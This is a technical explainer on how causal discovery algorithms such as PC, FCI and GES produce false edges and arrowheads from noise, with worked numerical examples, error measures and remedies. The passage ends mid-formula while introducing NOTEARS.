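# False causal graphs from causal discovery algorithms, and what they mean for interpretability

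## What causal discovery infers and what counts as a false result

Causal discovery means inferring a causal graph over several variables from data, usually data gathered without experiments. The input is a table with a row for each observation (a patient, a cell, a day) and a column for each variable. The output is a graph in which arrows connect some of the variables, and users read each arrow as a claim that one variable causes another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, causal modelling began in the 1920s with the American biologist Sewall Wright. Two later books have been especially influential: *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, and Judea Pearl's *Causality*. The method is appealing because experiments are often expensive, slow or impossible, while tables of measurements are plentiful.

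The algorithms also return arrows for tables in which no column causes another. Suppose someone fills ten columns from a random number generator. The table has 45 pairs of columns, so a test with a 5% false positive rate will, on average, declare about two pairs related. If those two pairs share a column, so that X and Z each appear related to Y but not to each other, a standard algorithm will usually draw X → Y ← Z, the same graph it would draw if X and Z really did cause Y.

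### What an arrow means

A causal graph is usually a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which arrows connect variables and never form a loop. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) gives the arrow an experimental meaning. If the graph contains X → Y and every other variable in it stays fixed, then forcing X to vary makes Y vary, but forcing Y to vary does not make X vary.

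A biologist who measures the activity of three genes, A, B and C, in many cells may find that all three rise and fall together. A might switch on B, which then switches on C (a chain, A → B → C), or B might drive both A and C (a common cause, A ← B → C). Knocking out A would change B and C if the chain is right, but would change neither if B is the common cause.

The two graphs cannot be distinguished from the measurements. Suppose every gene is scaled to variance 1, the effects are linear, the noise is Gaussian, and each arrow has a strength of 0.6. In the chain, A and C then have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which disappears among cells with the same value of B. Both results also hold for the common cause. In this setting the two graphs generate the same distribution, so a sample of any size fits both equally well.

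A collider, by contrast, is a variable that two arrows point into, such as B in A → B ← C. Here A and C are uncorrelated overall but become correlated once B is fixed. At the same arrow strengths, their partial correlation is −0.36 / 0.64, or about −0.56. *Causal Inference Sequence Part II* explains this with a thought experiment of Pearl's. A sprinkler turns on at random, whatever the weather, so you can't learn anything about rain from whether it is on. But wet grass is a common effect of rain and the sprinkler, so if the grass is wet and the sprinkler is off, it has probably rained.

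| True graph | Correlation of A and C | Same, with B fixed | Knocking out A changes | What data can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | 0.36 | 0 | B and C | A — B — C |
| A ← B → C | 0.36 | 0 | nothing else | A — B — C |
| A → B ← C | 0 | −0.56 | B | A → B ← C |

The general rule behind the table is d-separation, which Hitchcock (2010) defines as follows in *Supplement to Probabilistic Causation*. A path is any route along the edges of the graph, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables S blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no descendants in S. S d-separates two variables when it blocks every path between them. Descendants matter because an effect of the collider is evidence about the collider. For example, wet shoes are nearly as informative as wet grass.

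Two DAGs are Markov equivalent if they have the same d-separations. This happens exactly when they share a skeleton (the edges without their directions) and the same unshielded colliders (those whose two causes have no edge between them). Most algorithms therefore try to recover a CPDAG (completed partially directed acyclic graph), which represents a whole class of equivalent DAGs. It has an arrow where every DAG in the class has that arrow, and an undirected edge where they disagree on the direction. The undirected A — B — C covers both graphs in the first two rows and also the reversed chain A ← B ← C. A CPDAG without unshielded colliders has no arrows, which is why a mistaken collider is such a serious error.

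Some methods make additional assumptions that let them infer more, such as the direction of a single edge. For example, if effects are linear and the noise is not Gaussian, the noise is independent of the supposed cause only when the analyst fits the model in the right direction. If effects are linear but the noise is Gaussian, it is independent in both directions, so the analyst can't use this test to tell which is right.

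### What has to be true for the inference to work

A correlation table does not show which variables cause which. Inferring a causal graph from it requires assumptions about the world and about the sample, and four of these matter most.

The causal Markov condition is the assumption that each variable, given its direct causes, is independent of every variable it does not influence. In graph terms, if two variables are d-separated by a set of other variables, they are independent in the data's distribution given that set. For example, in the chain A → B → C, the remote cause A gives no further information about C once B is known.

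Faithfulness is the converse, that every independence in the distribution follows from the graph and none arises because effects cancel. It fails if, for example, A raises B by 0.6 and B raises C by 0.6, as before, but A also lowers C directly by 0.36. The two effects cancel, so A and C are independent even though A causes C both directly and through B. The only independence in the distribution is between A and C with nothing held fixed, which is exactly what the collider A → B ← C would produce. An algorithm with unlimited data would therefore return that collider, with the arrow between B and C reversed and the edge between A and C missing.

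In a finite sample, a near-cancellation can look like an exact one, even though only the exact one requires a coincidence. In *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control*, Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) compared the outcomes of independence tests with the true graphs for 1,000 randomly drawn linear Gaussian models with ten variables each, and found that apparent violations of faithfulness were very common.

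Most algorithms also assume there are no unmeasured common causes, meaning that every variable that directly influences two columns of the table is itself a column. This is called causal sufficiency. Finally, the rows must be independent draws from one unchanging process. Repeated measurements of the same patient break this assumption, and so does a machine whose calibration drifts during the study.

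Under these assumptions, and with correct decisions about independence, the standard algorithms converge on the true equivalence class as the sample grows without limit. Glymour and colleagues point out that this convergence in general comes with no error probability at any finite sample size and no confidence interval for the graph. Assumptions stronger than faithfulness can give stronger guarantees.

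### Tests and scores

Constraint-based methods build the graph from conditional independence tests. Each test checks whether two variables are unrelated once a given set of other variables is held fixed. If they are, that set is called a separating set for the pair. The best-known constraint-based method is the PC algorithm, whose name *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) traces to the first names of its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It starts with an edge between every pair of variables, deletes the edges that pass an independence test, and then directs as many of the remaining edges as it can. The test's significance level, α, is the rate at which a valid test reports a dependence where there is none, and its power is the rate at which it reports a dependence that exists. Because the test assumes independence by default, the algorithm deletes an edge whenever the evidence against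 independence is too weak. A missing edge in the finished graph may therefore mean that the two variables are unrelated, or that the sample was too small to show that they are related.

Instead of running a sequence of tests, score-based methods search for the graph with the best score, which rewards fit to the data and penalises complexity. A common score is the BIC (Bayesian information criterion), which subtracts half the logarithm of the sample size from the log-likelihood for each parameter. The standard example of a search is greedy equivalence search (GES). *An extensive simulation study evaluating the interaction of resampling techniques* (2025) notes that, under the Markov and faithfulness assumptions, finding the right equivalence class is the same task as finding the DAG with the fewest edges that can still produce the distribution. This justifies the preference for simplicity.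 PC and GES can disagree on finite samples, but Glymour and colleagues report that they reach the same class in the large-sample limit, under nearly the same assumptions.

### Two meanings of "no true causal links"

An analyst who worries that a returned graph may contain "no true causal links" could mean either of two situations, which need different remedies.

If the columns are independent, like the ones from the random number generator, the true graph and the correct output both have no edges. Any edge that appears is a false positive caused by chance variation in the sample. For a valid test, the significance level sets how often a single test produces a false positive.

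Or the columns may be dependent although none of them causes another. Call this non-causal dependence. A test that detects it has made no mistake, because the dependence is there, and a larger sample will only make it plainer. The mistake lies in reading the dependence as an arrow between the two columns. It can come about in at least three ways:

- **A hidden common cause.** An unmeasured gene U drives both Y and Z, and the table has columns for Y and Z only.
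- **Selection.** Whether a row enters the table depends on the values in it. Let the sprinkler run on half of all days and let it rain on half, independently, with either one enough to wet the grass. Someone who records only the days with wet grass will find that it rained on every day when the sprinkler was off, and on half of the days when it was on.
- **Shared drift.** Two quantities that both climb during the months of data collection will correlate across the rows even if they have nothing to do with each other. Time works here as an unmeasured common cause, and the rows are no longer draws from one unchanging process.

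FCI (Fast Causal Inference), a relative of PC, drops the assumption of no unmeasured common causes and can occasionally prove that one exists. Glymour and colleagues give an example with four measured variables, in which X causes Y, W causes Z, and a hidden U causes both Y and Z. The independences among the four are enough to show that Y and Z share a hidden cause, but no algorithm that relies on conditional independences alone could determine whether X causes Y, shares a hidden cause with it, or both.

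### Counting the errors

A returned graph can be wrong in three basic ways. A false adjacency is an edge, in either direction, between two variables that have no edge between them in the true graph. An arrowhead is false if the variable at the other end of the edge does not cause the variable it points to. A missed edge is in the true graph but not in the returned one.

All three errors can occur in a single analysis. The *Causal Discovery* chapter of *Applied Causal Inference* runs PC at its default settings on a well-known dataset of 11 signalling molecules in human cells, with 7,466 observations, and compares the output with the accepted pathway. PC returned an edge from PLC-γ to Mek that is not in the pathway, reversed the edge between PIP2 and PIP3, and missed several established edges, including the one from Mek to Erk. The accepted pathway is itself a little uncertain, since Glymour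 and colleagues mention further connections on which the experimental literature is not entirely consistent.

Separate counts of the three errors are hard to combine, and it is unclear how to treat directions that the data cannot determine. *Model Selection over Partially Ordered Sets* (Taeb, Bühlmann and Chandrasekaran, 2023) proposes a single measure based on ordering CPDAGs by the dependences they entail. One graph lies below another if the higher graph entails every dependence that the lower one does. The graph with no edges is at the bottom and represents no discoveries. A returned graph has no false discoveries if it lies below the true graph or is identical to it.

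When a returned graph Ĝ does entail such a dependence, the count of false discoveries against the true graph G* is

FD = (number of edges in Ĝ) − (largest number of edges in any CPDAG whose dependences Ĝ and G* both entail).

Jahn and colleagues restate this more intuitively as the smallest number of edges that one would have to delete from Ĝ to be left with a graph free of false discoveries. Dividing by the number of edges in Ĝ gives the false share, and the false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of that share. (Jahn and colleagues write FDR for the share itself.)

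Four small cases show how the measure behaves:

| True graph | Returned graph | False adjacencies | False arrowheads | Missed edges | FD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no edges | A → B ← C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A → B → C | A → B ← C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A → B → C | A — B — C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A → B → C and A → C | A → B ← C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When the columns are independent, every returned edge is false, so the false share is 100% if the algorithm returns any edge, and the FDR is the probability that it does. In the second row, the skeleton is correct, but one edge counts as false because the collider implies that A and C are dependent given B, which the chain rules out. Leaving an edge undirected, as in the third row, is not counted as an error.

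The last row repeats the cancellation example. The arrow from C to B is wrong, so a biologist who knocked out C would not change B. Yet FD is zero, because the true graph has all three edges and entails every dependence that the collider does. FD counts only false claims of dependence, so it misses a reversed arrow whenever the reversal adds no new dependence. Anyone who plans to intervene based on a graph should therefore check the arrowheads separately. FD also ignores missed edges, so a method that always returned an empty graph would make no false discoveries. This is why Taeb and colleagues set the goal as the largest graph that keeps false discoveries under control. Jahn and colleagues also assume that there are no unmeasured common causes, so their guarantees do not cover cases where one exists.

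Similar questions arise inside neural networks. An activation is the value that a unit or layer of a network takes on a given input, and activations recorded over many inputs form a table like any other. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that learns to decompose a layer's activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Each direction is called an SAE feature. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. Activation patching is an experiment in which a researcher replaces an internal activation with its value from another input and measures how the output changes.

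## How the PC algorithm turns chance correlations into arrows

PC first connects variables with edges, then orients those edges using results from the same tests. A chance correlation that leaves a false edge can therefore also produce a false arrowhead. The process is easy to follow with twenty columns of independent Gaussian noise, because the correct graph has no edges.

### The algorithm step by step

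*Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (Colombo and Maathuis, 2012) divides PC into three steps: finding the skeleton, directing the colliders, and directing any other edges whose direction follows from those.

PC begins the first step with an edge between every pair of variables, so 20 variables give 190 edges. In the first round it tests each pair with nothing held fixed and deletes the edge if the test finds no significant dependence. In the second round it retests each pair X and Y that still share an edge, with one other variable held fixed. The third round holds two variables fixed, and so on. PC picks the variables to hold fixed either from X's current neighbours or from Y's. When it deletes an edge, it stores the set it held fixed as the pair's separating set. The search stops when no variable has enough neighbours left to fill a set of the next size.

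Conditioning only on neighbours is enough as long as the tests are right. If two variables in a DAG have no edge between them, they are independent given the direct causes of one of them, and those causes are among its neighbours. The restriction also avoids many tests, but Franquesa Monés, Zhang and Uhler note in *On the Number of Conditional Independence Tests in Constraint-based Causal Discovery* that in the worst case the number of tests still grows exponentially with the largest number of neighbours any variable has.

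In the second step, PC checks every unshielded triple, X — Y — Z with no edge between X and Z. It directs the triple as X → Y ← Z if Y is not in the separating set it found for X and Z, and otherwise leaves the triple unchanged. When all the tests are correct, d-separation implies that Y is in none of the separating sets of X and Z if Y is a collider, and in all of them otherwise.

The third step applies three rules until none of them changes anything:

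1. If X → Y — Z and X and Z have no edge between them, direct Y → Z. The other direction would create a new collider.
2. If X — Y and there is also a route X → W → Y, direct X → Y. The other direction would create a loop.
3. If X — Y, and there are two routes X — W → Y and X — V → Y where W and V have no edge between them, direct X → Y. The other direction would create a loop or a new collider.

### Twenty columns of noise

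For Gaussian data the usual test is Fisher's z, which checks whether the partial correlation r of two variables is zero. With n rows and k variables held fixed, the test statistic is

z = √(n − k − 3) · ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)),

and at α = 0.05 the test reports a dependence when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. (Other kinds of data need other tests.)

Since all the columns are independent, each of the 190 first-round tests has probability α of giving a false positive. At α = 0.05, PC is left with 190 × 0.05 = 9.5 false edges on average. The average is 1.9 at α = 0.01 and 0.19 at α = 0.001. The number of rows doesn't affect these averages. A bigger sample lowers the correlation that counts as significant, from about 0.20 with 100 rows to about 0.02 with 10,000, but chance correlations shrink at the same rate.

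| α | False edges expected | Chance of at least one | False colliders expected | False edges that share a node with another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.5 | 99.99% | 8.1 | 84% |
| 0.01 | 1.9 | 85% | 0.34 | 30% |
| 0.001 | 0.19 | 17% | 0.003 | 4% |

These figures are for the graph after the first round. The last three columns are calculated as if the 190 tests were independent, which is nearly true here.

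The later rounds remove few of these edges. Take a table with 500 rows, where a correlation has to exceed about 0.088 to be significant. Suppose X and Y have a chance correlation of 0.09, Y and Z one of 0.10, and X and Z one of 0.05. With Z held fixed, the correlation of X and Y becomes

(0.09 − 0.05 × 0.10) / √((1 − 0.05²)(1 − 0.10²)) ≈ 0.086,

which is just under the threshold, so PC deletes the edge. Had X and Y started at 0.12, the result would have been 0.116 and the edge would have stayed. Holding a noise variable fixed changes a correlation by roughly the product of two small numbers, so only edges that barely passed the first round are at risk. There are also few tests to fail. At α = 0.05 a false edge has on average 1.8 other false edges touching it, so the second round adds only about 17 tests to the original 190.

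### Why false edges get arrowheads

About 180 of the 190 pairs lose their edge in the first round. PC holds no other variables fixed in that round, so it stores an empty separating set for each of these pairs. Suppose that two false edges, X — Y and Y — Z, share the node Y, and that X and Z are one of these pairs. The collider rule tells PC to draw X → Y ← Z if Y is not in the separating set of X and Z. That set is empty, so PC draws both arrows.

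PC stops testing X and Z once it deletes the edge between them, so it has not tested whether Y behaves like a common effect, which would require checking that X and Z become dependent when Y is held fixed.

With 20 choices for the middle variable Y and 171 pairs of outer variables X and Z for each, there are 3,420 possible triples. A triple becomes a false collider if both of its edges appear by chance and the outer pair tests as independent, which has probability α²(1 − α). At α = 0.05, that gives an average of 8.1 false colliders before later rounds prune edges. Two false edges that meet at Y can escape the collider rule if X and Z also looked dependent in the first round and PC later separated them with Y held fixed. But this requires chance correlations between all three pairs of variables, and a table of this size contains only about 0.14 such triangles on average.

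A false edge that shares no node with another stays undirected because neither the collider rule nor the three propagation rules can apply to it. On average, 1.5 of the 9.5 edges are isolated this way, and nearly all the others get a direction.

The graph PC returns on noise often looks more certain than a correct graph of real causes. For a real chain A → B → C, PC correctly returns A — B — C without any arrows, but on noise it directs most of the edges. A reader who treats the arrows of a CPDAG as established causal directions will trust the noise graph more than the chain. The graph also doesn't show p-values, so a correlation that barely passed the threshold produces the same arrow as a correlation of 0.9.

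A smaller α reduces false arrows more than false edges, because a false collider needs two chance correlations. Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.01 cuts the expected number of false edges by a factor of 5 and the expected number of false colliders by a factor of 24. Colombo and Maathuis recommend treating α as a tuning parameter for the graph's sparsity. α applies to each test separately, and the table shows that it can be very far from the probability that the finished graph contains an error.

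### Conflicting directions

With a few more false edges, the collider rule can assign opposite directions to the same edge. Suppose chance correlations produce the path A — B — C — D and PC separated all the other pairs in the first round. The separating sets for A and C and for B and D are then both empty, so the rule calls for both A → B ← C and B → C ← D. The edge between B and C points to B in the first collider and to C in the second.

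Colombo and Maathuis work through the same four-node case. In the software they used, the R package pcalg, the later collider overwrote the earlier one. The output was A → B → C ← D or A → B ← C ← D, depending on the order in which the program examined the triples. Both look like ordinary graphs, but each contradicts a test result. The first, for example, implies that A and C are dependent, although PC deleted the edge between them because they looked independent.

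A conflict means that at least one test result is wrong or one of PC's assumptions is false. For example, a hidden common cause of B and C would produce this pattern. The noise example has about six such four-node paths on average at α = 0.05, and about 0.06 at α = 0.01. An analyst should therefore set the software to mark conflicts instead of resolving them silently. Colombo and Maathuis do this with a two-headed arrow, B ↔ C, which in their version of PC marks a conflict and has no causal meaning.

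Edges that PC leaves unmarked may also be doubtful. *How PC-based Methods Err* (Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) describes a line of variables with two colliders. PC marks the edges between the colliders because they receive contradictory directions. The edges on the far side of each collider get unmarked arrows from the third step, but if one of the colliders is false, the arrows that PC derived from it are unreliable too.

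### How one wrong test spreads

Real tables contain both real effects and noise, and a chance correlation can make PC get a real effect wrong. Suppose A → B → C is a real chain and a noise column N happens to correlate with A. If PC finds N and B independent in the first round, it returns N → A ← B. The edge between N and A is false, and it has caused PC to reverse the real edge from A to B.

A missed dependence can do more harm than a false one. Suppose the true graph contains a long chain Cₖ → … → C₂ → C₁ → B, and B has two weak effects, A and D. This graph has no colliders, so the correct output has no arrows. But A and D are only weakly correlated, so the first-round test may miss the correlation. If it does, PC stores an empty separating set, draws A → B ← D, and uses its first propagation rule to direct B → C₁ → C₂ → … → Cₖ. One wrong test then produces k + 2 arrows, all backwards.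 Faller and Janzing (2025) note more generally, in *On Different Notions of Redundancy in Conditional-Independence-Based Discovery of Graphical Models*, that a single wrong test can change the graph by an arbitrarily large amount.

A wrong deletion also changes which tests PC runs afterwards. Colombo and Maathuis give an example with five variables, A to E, where the correct skeleton has every edge except A — B and B — D. B and D are independent given A and C. Suppose the tests get everything right except that C and D look independent given A and E. PC considers both deletions in the same round, and the result depends on which comes first:

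- If PC reaches B — D first, it correctly deletes that edge and then wrongly deletes C — D. The skeleton has one error.
- If PC reaches C — D first, C stops being a neighbour of D. The set {A, C} is now not contained in the neighbours of D, and it was never contained in the neighbours of B, because A and B have no edge. PC never runs the test that would have removed B — D, and the skeleton has two errors.

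In another of their examples, PC finds the right skeleton but the wrong arrows. B lies between A and C in a chain, so A and C are independent given B. A test also wrongly finds them independent given D. PC is right to remove the edge between A and C whichever test it uses, but if it tries D first, it stores {D} as the separating set. Because B is missing from that set, PC turns the chain into the false collider A → B ← C.

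### Variable order and PC-stable

Both of these results depend on the order of the columns in the table, which should have nothing to do with what causes what. The effect is usually small with few variables. To see how large it can get, Colombo and Maathuis ran PC at α = 0.01 on the expression levels of 5,361 yeast genes in only 63 samples, using the original column order and 25 random ones.

Each skeleton had roughly 5,000 edges. About 1,500 of these appeared in every ordering, another 1,500 in at least half, and about 2,000 in at most half. The directions were much less stable. On average PC directed about 4,790 of the 5,080 edges, but only 7 arrows were the same in all 26 runs. The graphs were also used to rank the effects of genes on one another, and the rankings were compared with experiments that had deleted 234 genes one at a time. Some column orders gave much better rankings than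 a previously published one, while others were no better than random guessing.

The number of variables partly explains this. The table has more than 14 million pairs of genes, so even if no gene affected any other, the first round would leave about 144,000 edges and each gene would have more than 50 false neighbours. The algorithm therefore has many sets to try in later rounds and deletes a large share of the edges, unlike in the 20-column example. Each deletion changes the sets available to the next test, so the order matters a great deal.

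Colombo and Maathuis propose a variant, PC-stable, that removes the order dependence from the skeleton. At the start of each round, it records every variable's neighbours and uses these lists until the round ends, even if it deletes edges in the meantime. In the five-variable example, with either order, PC-stable deletes both B — D and C — D, which leaves one error.

On the yeast data, PC-stable returned 2,086 edges. It kept all of the roughly 1,500 edges that PC had found in every ordering and discarded most of the unstable ones. In simulations on 250 random graphs, each with 1,000 variables and 50 rows of data, PC-stable made fewer skeleton errors than PC at every α tried. It runs more tests and so deletes more edges, and more of the extra deletions were false edges than true ones. With 50 variables and 1,000 rows, the two versions performed almost identically.

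PC-stable still stores only one separating set for each pair of variables, and which one depends on the column order. In the yeast data, it directed about 1,440 of the 2,086 edges it found, and shuffling the columns could still change these arrows.

### Conservative PC

Conservative PC directs a collider only after running the tests that PC skips. The method comes from Ramsey, Zhang and Spirtes (2006), in *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference*. For every unshielded triple X — Y — Z, it tests X and Z given every subset of the neighbours of X and every subset of the neighbours of Z, and collects all the sets that separate them. It then applies the following rule:

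- If Y is in none of the separating sets, the triple is a collider.
- If Y is in all of them, the triple is not a collider.
- If Y is in some but not others, or if no set separates X and Z, the triple is ambiguous, and conservative PC draws no conclusion from it.

The propagation rules then use only the unambiguous triples. With perfect tests and faithful data, this gives the same graph as PC. Ramsey and colleagues developed the rule to handle certain violations of faithfulness, but it also reduces errors from noise. In their simulations, it produced significantly fewer false arrowheads than PC at realistic sample sizes and ran almost as fast.

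In the 20-column example, PC draws a false collider X → Y ← Z because it found X and Z independent with nothing held fixed. Conservative PC also tests them with Y held fixed. All three columns are noise, so X and Z are still independent, and the test will nearly always find this. Y is then in one separating set and missing from another, so conservative PC marks the triple as ambiguous and keeps the false edges without directions.

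Faller and Janzing explain why this additional test is so informative. Once PC has found that X and Z are each related to Y but not to each other, some other test results follow for any probability distribution. For example, X and Y must also be dependent given Z, so confirming this with a test adds no support for the graph. But the dependence of X and Z given Y follows only if a faithful DAG generated the data. Testing for it could therefore contradict the graph, and for a collider produced by noise it usually will.

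Conservative PC also leaves weak but real colliders without arrows. Suppose A → B ← C, where each arrow has strength 0.2 and every variable is scaled to variance 1. With about 100 rows, a test at α = 0.05 has an even chance of detecting a given edge. The correlation between A and C with B held fixed is only about −0.04, so an even chance of detecting it requires about 2,200 rows. At sample sizes in between, conservative PC will often find both edges but mark the triple ambiguous.

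Colombo and Maathuis found conservative PC too cautious in practice and proposed a majority rule, which marks a triple as ambiguous only when Y is in exactly half of the sets that separate X and Z. In noise, every set should separate X and Z, and Y is then in exactly half of them because each set without Y has a counterpart with Y added. The majority rule therefore also treats a typical noise triple as ambiguous, but with larger neighbourhoods a single stray test result can break the tie.

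On the yeast data, the two rules gave nearly the same answer. Combined with PC-stable, each directed only about 90 of the 2,086 edges. The other 1,350 or so arrows that PC-stable drew without them depended on which separating set the program happened to find first. This does not prove that those arrows were false, since 63 samples are too few to confirm most real colliders.

Tetrad, a widely used causal discovery program, makes these options easy to use. Its manual page *Conservative PC (CPC)* lists separate settings for the order-independent skeleton search, conservative colliders and two-headed edges. Tetrad also has an option for independence tests that control the false discovery rate.

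### Which errors show in the output

An analyst who does not know the true graph can still check whether the returned graph agrees with the test results used to build it. Faltenbacher and colleagues call a result incoherent if the graph implies independence where a test found dependence, or the reverse. Their coherency score is the share of PC's tests that agree with the graph. Computing it requires no new tests and takes less than a second for eight variables.

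In tests on 10,400 random DAGs with 4 to 9 variables, 1,000 rows of data each and strong effects, at α = 0.05, the coherency score was lower on average when the returned graph was further from the true one. The score can also show problems that don't appear in PC's usual output. For example, PC returns a graph without any conflicts for a common demonstration dataset of 392 cars with six features, but the coherency score is 0.917. In the independence tests, fuel economy and engine displacement are independent given any of three pairs of other features, and only one of those pairs includes horsepower. Whether PC makes horsepower a collider between fuel economy and displacement therefore depends on which pair it tries first.

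Faltenbacher and colleagues prove that the score misses a wrong graph exactly when some distribution faithful to that graph could have produced all the recorded test results. In that case, no one could find the error from the test results and the graph alone.

One of their examples is the chain X → Y → Z with effects of 0.2. The correlation between X and Z is then about 0.04, and with 1,000 rows a test at α = 0.05 misses it about three times in four. PC then returns X → Y ← Z, which agrees with every test it ran. (The authors say that most runs make this error even with 10,000 rows, but a standard correlation test of that size should detect the correlation about 97% of the time.)

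A single false collider in the noise example is undetectable for the same reason. X and Y looked dependent, as did Y and Z, while X and Z looked independent. The collider implies all three results, so its coherency score is a perfect 1. Only larger clusters of false edges, such as the path of four, force a contradiction. A version of PC that also tests X and Z with Y held fixed would expose the false collider.

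Faltenbacher and colleagues also suggest computing the score on larger and larger parts of the data to distinguish sampling error from a violated assumption, by seeing whether the score improves. In one simulation, they arranged four variables in a ring and gave each neighbouring pair a hidden common cause. The average number of conflicts was 1.3 with 50 rows, 3.1 with 100, 3.6 with 1,000 and 3.4 with 10,000, so more data did not remove them. But if every pair shares a hidden cause, PC returns a graph with all possible edges, and no conflict appears at any sample size.

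Conflicts that persist as the sample grows can come from hidden causes or from noise. They persist in the 20-column example because the number of false edges stays the same at a fixed α. Lowering α on a large sample distinguishes the two explanations. Conflicts from noise quickly become rare, since each requires at least three chance correlations, while conflicts from strong hidden causes remain.

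### FCI on the same noise

Analysts usually choose FCI when they suspect hidden common causes. According to *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025), hidden causes can leave false edges in PC's skeleton. Sometimes no set of measured variables separates the pair joined by an edge. In other cases a separating set exists, but it includes variables that are not neighbours of either one, so PC never tries it. FCI tests additional sets to find the ones PC misses, and it gives its edges a weaker meaning to account for pairs that no set can separate.

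FCI starts by running PC's skeleton search and collider rule, so it begins with the same 9.5 false edges on average. Its additional tests may delete a few that barely survived PC's tests. It then applies the collider rule again, followed by ten propagation rules of its own. A circle at the end of an edge means that FCI could not determine whether that end should be an arrowhead or a tail. An isolated false edge becomes X o–o Y, which leaves open whether X causes Y, Y causes X or a hidden variable causes both. A false collider becomes X o→ Y ←o Z. The arrowheads at Y mean only that Y does not cause X or Z, which is true because the variables are noise. The edges are still wrong, because each one implies some kind of causal connection.

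The result is worse for the path of four. PC cannot satisfy both colliders, but FCI can, because it allows an edge to have two arrowheads. It returns A o→ B ↔ C ←o D. In FCI's output, B ↔ C means that B and C share a hidden common cause and that neither causes the other, whereas in Colombo and Maathuis's version of PC it only marks a conflict. FCI therefore reports a hidden common cause on the basis of three chance correlations that PC would have flagged as a conflict. An analyst who plans to switch from PC to FCI because PC reported conflicts should first check that the edges involved remain at a smaller α.

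## How score-based methods find edges in noise

Score-based methods can produce false positives, as PC does, even though they have no significance level. An algorithm that adds an edge whenever the score improves will sometimes add one because of a chance correlation. How often this happens depends on the penalty for extra edges and, with some methods, on the units of measurement.

### Greedy equivalence search

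Greedy equivalence search (GES) starts with no edges. It scores every edge it could add, adds the one that improves the score most, and repeats until no addition helps. It then deletes edges in the same way until no deletion helps. The search moves between CPDAGs rather than individual DAGs, which works because BIC gives all DAGs in an equivalence class the same score.

Let X and Y be two independent Gaussian columns with n rows and a sample correlation of r. An edge from X to Y replaces the mean of Y with a regression line, which multiplies the unexplained variance of Y by 1 − r². This raises the log-likelihood by −(n/2) ln(1 − r²). The edge also adds one parameter, for which BIC subtracts ½ ln n. GES therefore gains by adding the edge if

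−n ln(1 − r²) > ln n.

For small r, the left side is close to n r². Because the columns are independent, √n · r is approximately standard normal, so n r² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The probability that a false edge improves the score is the probability that such a variable exceeds ln n. BIC therefore acts as an independence test whose significance level falls as the sample grows.

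The Akaike information criterion (AIC) subtracts 1 for each parameter whatever the sample size, so the threshold for n r² is always 2, which corresponds to a significance level of about 16%.

For the twenty columns of noise from the PC example, with their 190 pairs, this gives:

| Score | Rows | Threshold for n r² | Equivalent α | False edges expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
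| BIC | 100 | 4.6 | 3.2% | 6.1 | 99.8% |
| BIC | 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.86% | 1.6 | 81% |
| BIC | 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.24% | 0.5 | 37% |
| BIC, penalty doubled | 1,000 | 13.8 | 0.02% | 0.04 | 4% |
| AIC | any | 2 | 16% | 30 | nearly 100% |

These figures are the numbers of pairs for which adding an edge to an empty graph would improve its score. The deletion phase removes few of these edges, because deleting one would usually lower the score.

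BIC becomes stricter only slowly as rows are added, because its penalty grows with ln n. It takes about 580,000 rows to bring the chance of any false edge among twenty columns below 5%. With the penalty doubled, about 760 rows are enough. In FGES, Tetrad's version of GES, this multiplier is a setting called the penalty discount. *Robustness of Algorithms for Causal Structure Learning to Hyperparameter Choice* (Machlanski, Samothrakis and Clarke, 2023) lists its default as 2.0. A paper that reports only "GES with BIC" therefore omits a setting that strongly affects its false positive rate.

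*Assumption violations in causal discovery and the robustness of score matching* (Montagna, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2023) lists GES as unsuited to non-Gaussian noise because it maximises a Gaussian likelihood. But the table still roughly applies to independent non-Gaussian columns with finite variance, because √n · r is approximately normal with enough rows.

### How GES directs false edges

Suppose GES has found two false edges, one between X and Y and one between Y and Z. PC would almost always direct them as a collider. GES instead compares the score of the collider X → Y ← Z with that of X — Y — Z, which represents the chains and the common cause. Both have two edges and therefore the same penalty, so the comparison depends only on how well each fits the data.

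Adding an edge between X and Z to either the chain (X → Y → Z) or the collider (X → Y ← Z) gives the complete graph on three variables, which fits equally well whichever way its arrows point. The collider fits worse than the complete graph only to the extent that X and Z are correlated, and the chain only to the extent that they are correlated with Y held fixed. The collider therefore fits better than the chain exactly when X and Z are more strongly correlated with Y held fixed than when Y is free to vary.

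This rule is sensible for real effects. In the collider from the first section, the two correlations were −0.56 and 0, and in the chain they were 0 and 0.36. In noise, the two correlations are nearly equal, and which one is larger is random.

If Y has a chance correlation of 0.10 with both X and Z in 1,000 rows of data, each edge raises the log-likelihood by 5.0. This exceeds the BIC penalty of 3.5 per edge, so both edges stay. If X and Z have a correlation of −0.02, holding Y fixed changes it to −0.030, and the collider fits better than the chain by 0.26 units of log-likelihood. If their correlation is +0.02, holding Y fixed reduces it to 0.010, and the chain fits better by 0.15. The sign of a correlation well within sampling error therefore determines whether the graph has two arrows or none. In the first case, the data are only about 1.3 times as likely under the collider as under the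 chain, but the output doesn't show this margin.

With the two edges fixed at 0.10, the collider scores best in about 44% of samples. GES therefore draws fewer false arrowheads than PC for the same number of false edges, but those it draws have no better basis.

### Graph search as continuous optimisation

GES changes one edge at a time. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, turned the search into a problem for standard numerical optimisers, which can adjust all edges at once. Their method, NOTEARS, fits a matrix W in which the entry wᵢⱼ is the weight of the arrow from variable i to variable j. A weight of zero means no arrow. For a data matrix X with n rows and d columns, NOTEARS minimises

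(1/2n) ‖X − XW‖² + λ Σ |wᵢⱼ|

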